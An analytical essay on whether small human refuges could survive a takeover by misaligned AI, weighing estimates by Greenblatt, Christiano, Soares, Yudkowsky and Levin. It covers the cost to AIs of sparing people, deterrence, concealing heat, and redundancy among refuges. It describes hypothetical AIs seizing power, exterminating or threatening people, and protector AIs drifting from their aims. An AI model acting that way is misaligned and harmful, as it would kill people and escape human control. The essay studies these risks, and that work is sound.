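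In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green defend refuges against much of Beckstead's criticism but agree with him here. They class malicious superintelligence as "always overkill" and think refuges are no use if the biosphere takes more than 10 to 50 years to recover.

These objections assume that the refuge is temporary and that its residents have no powerful allies. A permanent habitat doesn't need the surface to recover, as long as it can replace everything that wears out. In principle, this answers the objection about environmental damage, but nobody has built such a habitat.

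The reply is weaker against a hostile force. Human-friendly AIs could supply the refuge, warn it of danger, bargain for it and make an attack require more resources. But if the majority badly wanted the residents dead, the friendly minority could not stop them, and Beckstead would be right. A protector helps mainly against AIs that are indifferent to people or only mildly hostile.

A sealed refuge could also outlast an attack that doesn't involve searching for survivors, though not an AI that kept looking for it. Beckstead accepts that a pandemic engineered to kill everyone might leave a refuge's occupants as the only survivors. He doubts this would happen, partly because someone would also have to infect more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus that turns the world's robots against people until the robots run out of energy.

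### What it would cost AIs to keep people alive

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated what would happen to people if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He uses "misaligned" to mean flagrantly going against the developers' intentions. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. People might die, he writes, because killing them helps the AIs take over, because the AIs want them dead, or because industrial expansion makes the Earth unliveable.

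Greenblatt argues that AIs could prevent deaths from industrial expansion at a tiny cost, most of which comes from delay. AIs that want to spread through the universe lose a little by waiting, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach anything within about 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so

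share lost per year of delay ≈ 3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

He thinks that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AIs could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while they moved people in. Leaving the Earth liveable would mean doing more of the building in space, which he expects would delay the expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one. Storing people as uploads (computer copies of their brains) might take only a trillionth of the AIs' resources. AIs with a very slight wish to spare people might therefore shelter them but not keep the Earth liveable.

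The argument has three exceptions. Some AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters. Others might mean to save people but never do it, as people neglect easy errands. Or several AIs might be racing to build industry and unable to coordinate, so each would lose a substantial share of its resources if it stopped to save anyone.

The last exception describes competing AI economies. Suppose that the AI economy doubles every six months and that human-friendly AIs own 10% of it. If they alone stopped growing for a month, their share would fall to 9%. If they stopped for a year, it would fall to 2.7%, and their rivals would keep growing and ruin the surface anyway.

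A small refuge is much less of a burden, because moving 1,000 people indoors doesn't require anyone to pause. In an economy that used ten times as much energy as humanity does today, Turyshev's habitat would need about one ten-millionth of the total. A race is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that AIs would save everyone than to doubt that they would save a few thousand people.

### Estimates of how many people would die

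Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect payment from someone who cares, such as aliens they meet later. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and works. Allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that don't want fast growth, he reaches these estimates, all of which assume that a takeover has happened:

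| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including extinction | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead, or do something as bad to them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction, and an average of about half of all people dying.

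He later became more pessimistic. In a comment, he put the chance that AIs would care enough to spend even a ten-billionth of their resources on people at about 35%. He thought there was a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, if they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction from 15% to 25%. If his other estimates stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third. These are one person's rough guesses, and he has changed them a lot within a few years.

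John Clark Levin (2026), replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, expects that either few people or nearly everyone would die. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so the AIs would either lose or have a reason to exterminate humans. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they collapse, and then deaths soar. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

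Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and outcomes in which a tiny number of people are kept alive in zoo-like conditions. Residents of a refuge for a few thousand could be among that tiny number, so someone could share his pessimism about humanity as a whole and still think a refuge might survive. His argument about resistance suggests that residents would be safer if they clearly posed no threat.

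### Whether a low price is enough

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would have several reasons to kill them. It could burn living things for energy as well as using the Sun. If it enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them looks easier than watching them all.

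Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on these gains. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth liveable might delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is around $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so little at stake for the AI, even a weak preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would decide what it did.

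Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AIs. An AI that grows a few days faster can win a much larger share of resources, even though this adds almost nothing to the total that all the AIs will eventually have. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he doubts there would be long fights over resources. Christiano's concern is more relevant to a world of rival AI economies, where no one has such a lead.

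Another participant addressed the concern that survivors might build a rival AI. Assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would cost little compared with feeding and housing that person. The guards would remove one motive for killing the residents, but would also give the protectors more power over them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight just because the amount is small. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who could use it. He would run out of money before granting three billion such requests, and there are far more possible requests than that. Yudkowsky agrees that keeping humans alive would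 take little energy. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone if a superintelligence wanted to keep them alive.

A reader of Greenblatt's post made a similar point using fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Saving the Earth might mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion, and an AI that slightly liked people might still much prefer to use that galaxy for something else. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources however large they turn out to be. He finds this kind fairly natural, but his critics suspect it is a human habit that a more advanced mind would not share.

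So the two sides mostly agree about how much AIs would give up by sparing people, and disagree about what AIs would want. A protected refuge depends less on what most AIs want, because it assumes that some human-friendly AIs are willing to spend resources on protecting it. The majority only has to decide that a few sites aren't worth the trouble of taking, which doesn't require any kindness toward people.

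### Guarding a few sites instead of a planet

If human-friendly AIs defended everything within 10 kilometres of each of ten refuges, they would be guarding about 3,100 square kilometres, or one part in 160,000 of the Earth's surface. They would also need less control over industry. Heat and gas from any factory spread around the world, so keeping the surface liveable requires some control over every large industry, which a minority of AIs can't impose. A sealed refuge needs only nearby AIs to leave it alone, unless the damage outside goes as far as a runaway greenhouse effect.

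However, a refuge would leave almost everyone outside, and its residents would give up the air, rain and sunlight that the Earth provides. Each resident of Turyshev's habitat needs about 20 kilowatts of power and 30 tonnes of equipment to replace them.

Putting the survivors in a few places also makes them easier to kill. Suppose the protectors hold 1% of all military strength and divide it equally among ten refuges. If the other 99% attacked one refuge, the attackers would have 990 times the strength of its defenders. Even if all the defenders were in one place, the attackers would have 99 times their strength. The protectors couldn't win either fight, so they have to prevent an attack.

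A refuge could also weaken efforts to save people on the surface. Once a few thousand people were safe, their protectors might bargain less hard for everyone else, and other AIs could claim that humanity had already been provided for.

Turyshev offers a way to compare an off-world refuge with prevention or protection on Earth. Leaving aside other benefits, the refuge is the better investment only if

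chance of disaster × (refuge's success rate − alternative's success rate) > extra cost

where the extra cost is a fraction of the value of avoiding the loss. He takes an alternative that works half the time and an extra cost of one thousandth. A refuge that works 90% of the time is then worth building if the chance of disaster is above 0.25%. If it works only 60% of the time, the chance must be above 1%. If it works no better than the alternative, it isn't worth any extra cost as protection.

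The same test applies to a refuge on Earth. While human-friendly AIs can still influence rules for the whole economy, protecting the surface may well be a better use of their resources, and it would save far more people. But their influence could shrink later, and they would need to start some refuges before then because an unfinished refuge protects nobody.

### Hiding the refuge

Secrecy could help against both attackers and miners, but everything a refuge does produces heat, which could reveal its location. With a steam-driven reactor, Turyshev's habitat would give off 59 megawatts of heat. Spread over one square kilometre of ground, that would warm the surface by a few degrees, which satellites can already detect. The habitat's pipes would have to spread the heat over about 900 square kilometres to avoid more than doubling the natural heat flow from the Earth there.

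Disguise might work better. If the AI economy used a thousand times as much energy as humanity does today, its waste heat would average about 39 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. The refuge would give off the same amount of heat as 1.5 square kilometres of average surface, so its protectors could present it as another factory. But inspections, delivery records or curious neighbours could expose it. Beckstead gives the example of a secret bunker that the US government built for Congress under a West Virginia resort, which a journalist exposed.

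Hiding is harder in space. With the less efficient reactor in Turyshev's study, the habitat gives off 95.5 megawatts of heat. A sunlit asteroid 300 metres across emits about as much infrared at Earth's distance from the Sun, and astronomers already find asteroids of that size. Inside a 10-kilometre asteroid between Mars and Jupiter, the same heat would be less than 1% of the sunlight the rock absorbs, and the residents could hide it by spreading it evenly over the surface. But miners might still dig into the asteroid without knowing that anyone was inside.

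The sea is the best place to hide heat. A current moving at 10 centimetres a second through an area 100 metres square would carry away 59 megawatts while warming by only about a hundredth of a degree. Turchin and Green recommend nuclear submarines as refuges partly because the surrounding water cools their reactors. Submarines are also designed to hide and can move away from danger, whereas bunkers stay in one place and their locations tend to become known.

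Their main example is the American Ohio class, which has a crew of 155. Each submarine carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes. If food and other supplies replaced the missiles, at 5 kilograms per person a day, they would last

24 × 59,000 kg ÷ (155 × 5 kg) ≈ 1,827 days

or five years. That is also about the longest that Turchin and Green think a submarine could last without an overhaul in port, because hulls corrode, marine life grows on them and machinery breaks. The longest known underwater mission lasted only about three months. They estimate that converting one old submarine would cost up to $1 billion, and a fleet of about ten purpose-built ones around $100 billion.

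Five years is too short for people who can never return to land. The living space and farm of Turyshev's habitat would take up about 18 times the volume of an Ohio-class submarine, and its factories would need still more space, so a fixed base on the seabed would suit it better. Turchin and Green report a related idea from the novelist David Brin, in which a submarine supplies power and transport to a larger moored base. Neither design would be safe if the AI economy mined the seabed or filled the ocean with sensors.

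Hiding also conflicts with looking harmless. Turchin and Green want to paint their submarine yellow, give it an international crew and have it broadcast a signal so that nobody mistakes it for a warship. The crew could switch the signal off if they needed to hide. The protectors of a permanent refuge would also have to choose between hiding it and declaring it, since other AIs can't promise to respect a site they don't know about. If there were several refuges, the protectors could declare some and hide the rest.

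### Deterrence and bargaining

A declared refuge depends on other AIs seeing that they would lose more than they gained by taking it. They would gain a small plot of land and 30,000 tonnes of used equipment that their own factories could easily make. The protectors only need to be able to cause more damage than the site is worth, even if they couldn't win a war. For example, they could wreck a few mines or refuse to supply a part that their rivals need.

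This kind of deterrence works against encroachment but fails against an AI that hates people or fears what they might build. It could also fail against an AI that behaves irrationally. Levin points out that when today's AIs defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into something like hallucination or a malicious persona, which makes it risky to count on an AI to calculate carefully.

The protectors' concern for people also makes them vulnerable to threats. An AI with no interest in the residents could threaten to kill them to win territory from the AIs that care. Greenblatt mentions threats as one of the few reasons anyone would deliberately harm a powerless group. A firm policy of never giving in would make threats less useful, but the protectors would have to convince their rivals that they meant it, and residents might be killed in the process.

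Bargaining takes fewer resources than fighting if the deal holds. Human-friendly AIs with 1% of the world's resources could offer more than 1,000 times the average value of the land around ten refuges. They would also represent people in negotiations. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity.

Yudkowsky warns against expecting too much from trade. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain by trading even if one is better at making everything, but it doesn't show that the stronger country gains more from trading than from taking the weaker one's land. Horses had no protection once cars made their work worth less than their hay. By that reasoning, people with nothing valuable to sell can't buy safety, and their protectors would have to supply the resources for it every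 year.

A deal lasts only while the parties have something to lose by breaking it. AIs of similar strength might respect small owners' property because any of them could become a small owner later. If one AI came to dominate the rest, it would no longer have that reason, and the refuge's safety would depend on whether that AI cared about people at all.

### Why more refuges may not be safer

Spreading people among several refuges protects them from local disasters. Suppose there are n refuges, and each has a chance p of being lost for reasons of its own. There is also a chance c of a common-cause failure that destroys all of them. The chance of losing every refuge is

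c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With ten refuges, a 50% chance of losing each one and a 20% chance of a common cause, this is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.2008

or about 20%. If the failures were all independent, it would be 0.1%.

| Number of refuges | No common cause | 1% chance of a common cause | 20% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 25.8% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 13.4% | 30% |
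| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 20.1% |

In the last column, going from one refuge to five cuts the risk by more than half. Going from ten to a hundred, or making each of the ten twice as reliable, would cut it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the chance of a common cause would cut the total risk to about 10%.

Several things could destroy every refuge at once. The refuges might run the same faulty software or depend on one supplier of parts, or their residents might catch the same engineered disease from shared deliveries. The majority of AIs might decide to exterminate people everywhere. All the refuges might also rely on the same protector, and its defeat would expose them all. Copies of one AI don't count as separate protectors, because they would probably share the same flaws and be vulnerable to the same hacks.

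The remedy is to make the refuges different. Suppose that the ten refuges form two groups of five, with different locations, software and protectors. If each group has its own 20% chance of a common-cause failure, and nothing can destroy both groups together, the chance of losing all ten falls to

0.225 × 0.225 = 0.05

or 5%. In practice some dangers would still threaten both groups, such as a majority that wanted everyone dead. Putting one group under the sea and the other on Mars would help against a ruined Earth, but perhaps not against an attacker who could reach both.

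Rebuilding helps with isolated losses. If the 50% risk is spread evenly over a century, protectors with ten refuges would lose one about every 14 years. If they could build a replacement within a year or two, most of the refuges would nearly always be working. But they could not rebuild after a disaster that also destroyed their factories.

### If the protectors fail

Human-friendly AIs could lose relative power without being defeated in a conflict. Suppose they hold 10% of all resources and grow by 3% a year, because they spend some of their income on people and avoid harmful industries, while their rivals grow by 5%. After a century, their resources would be 19 times as large, but their share would have fallen to 1.6%. They could supply the refuge more easily than before, but defending it would be harder because that depends on their strength compared with everyone else's.

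A protector AI might also stop being friendly. It will probably redesign itself many times, and its successors may not share its aims. Or it may care about something close to people but not about the people it protects. Soares expects an AI slightly fond of something like humanity to build an optimized imitation and not consider the original worth keeping. He compares this with people who preserve a landscape but rearrange it to suit their own taste. The residents of a refuge would have little defence against a protector that wanted to improve them.

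Several protectors could watch one another for such changes, as long as no single one controlled the refuge's air, power and outer doors. They could agree in advance who would take over if one of them disappeared or turned against the residents. The refuge would need enough stored parts to keep working during the handover. With a century's supply, the residents would have time to find a new protector, unless a neighbour took the site first.
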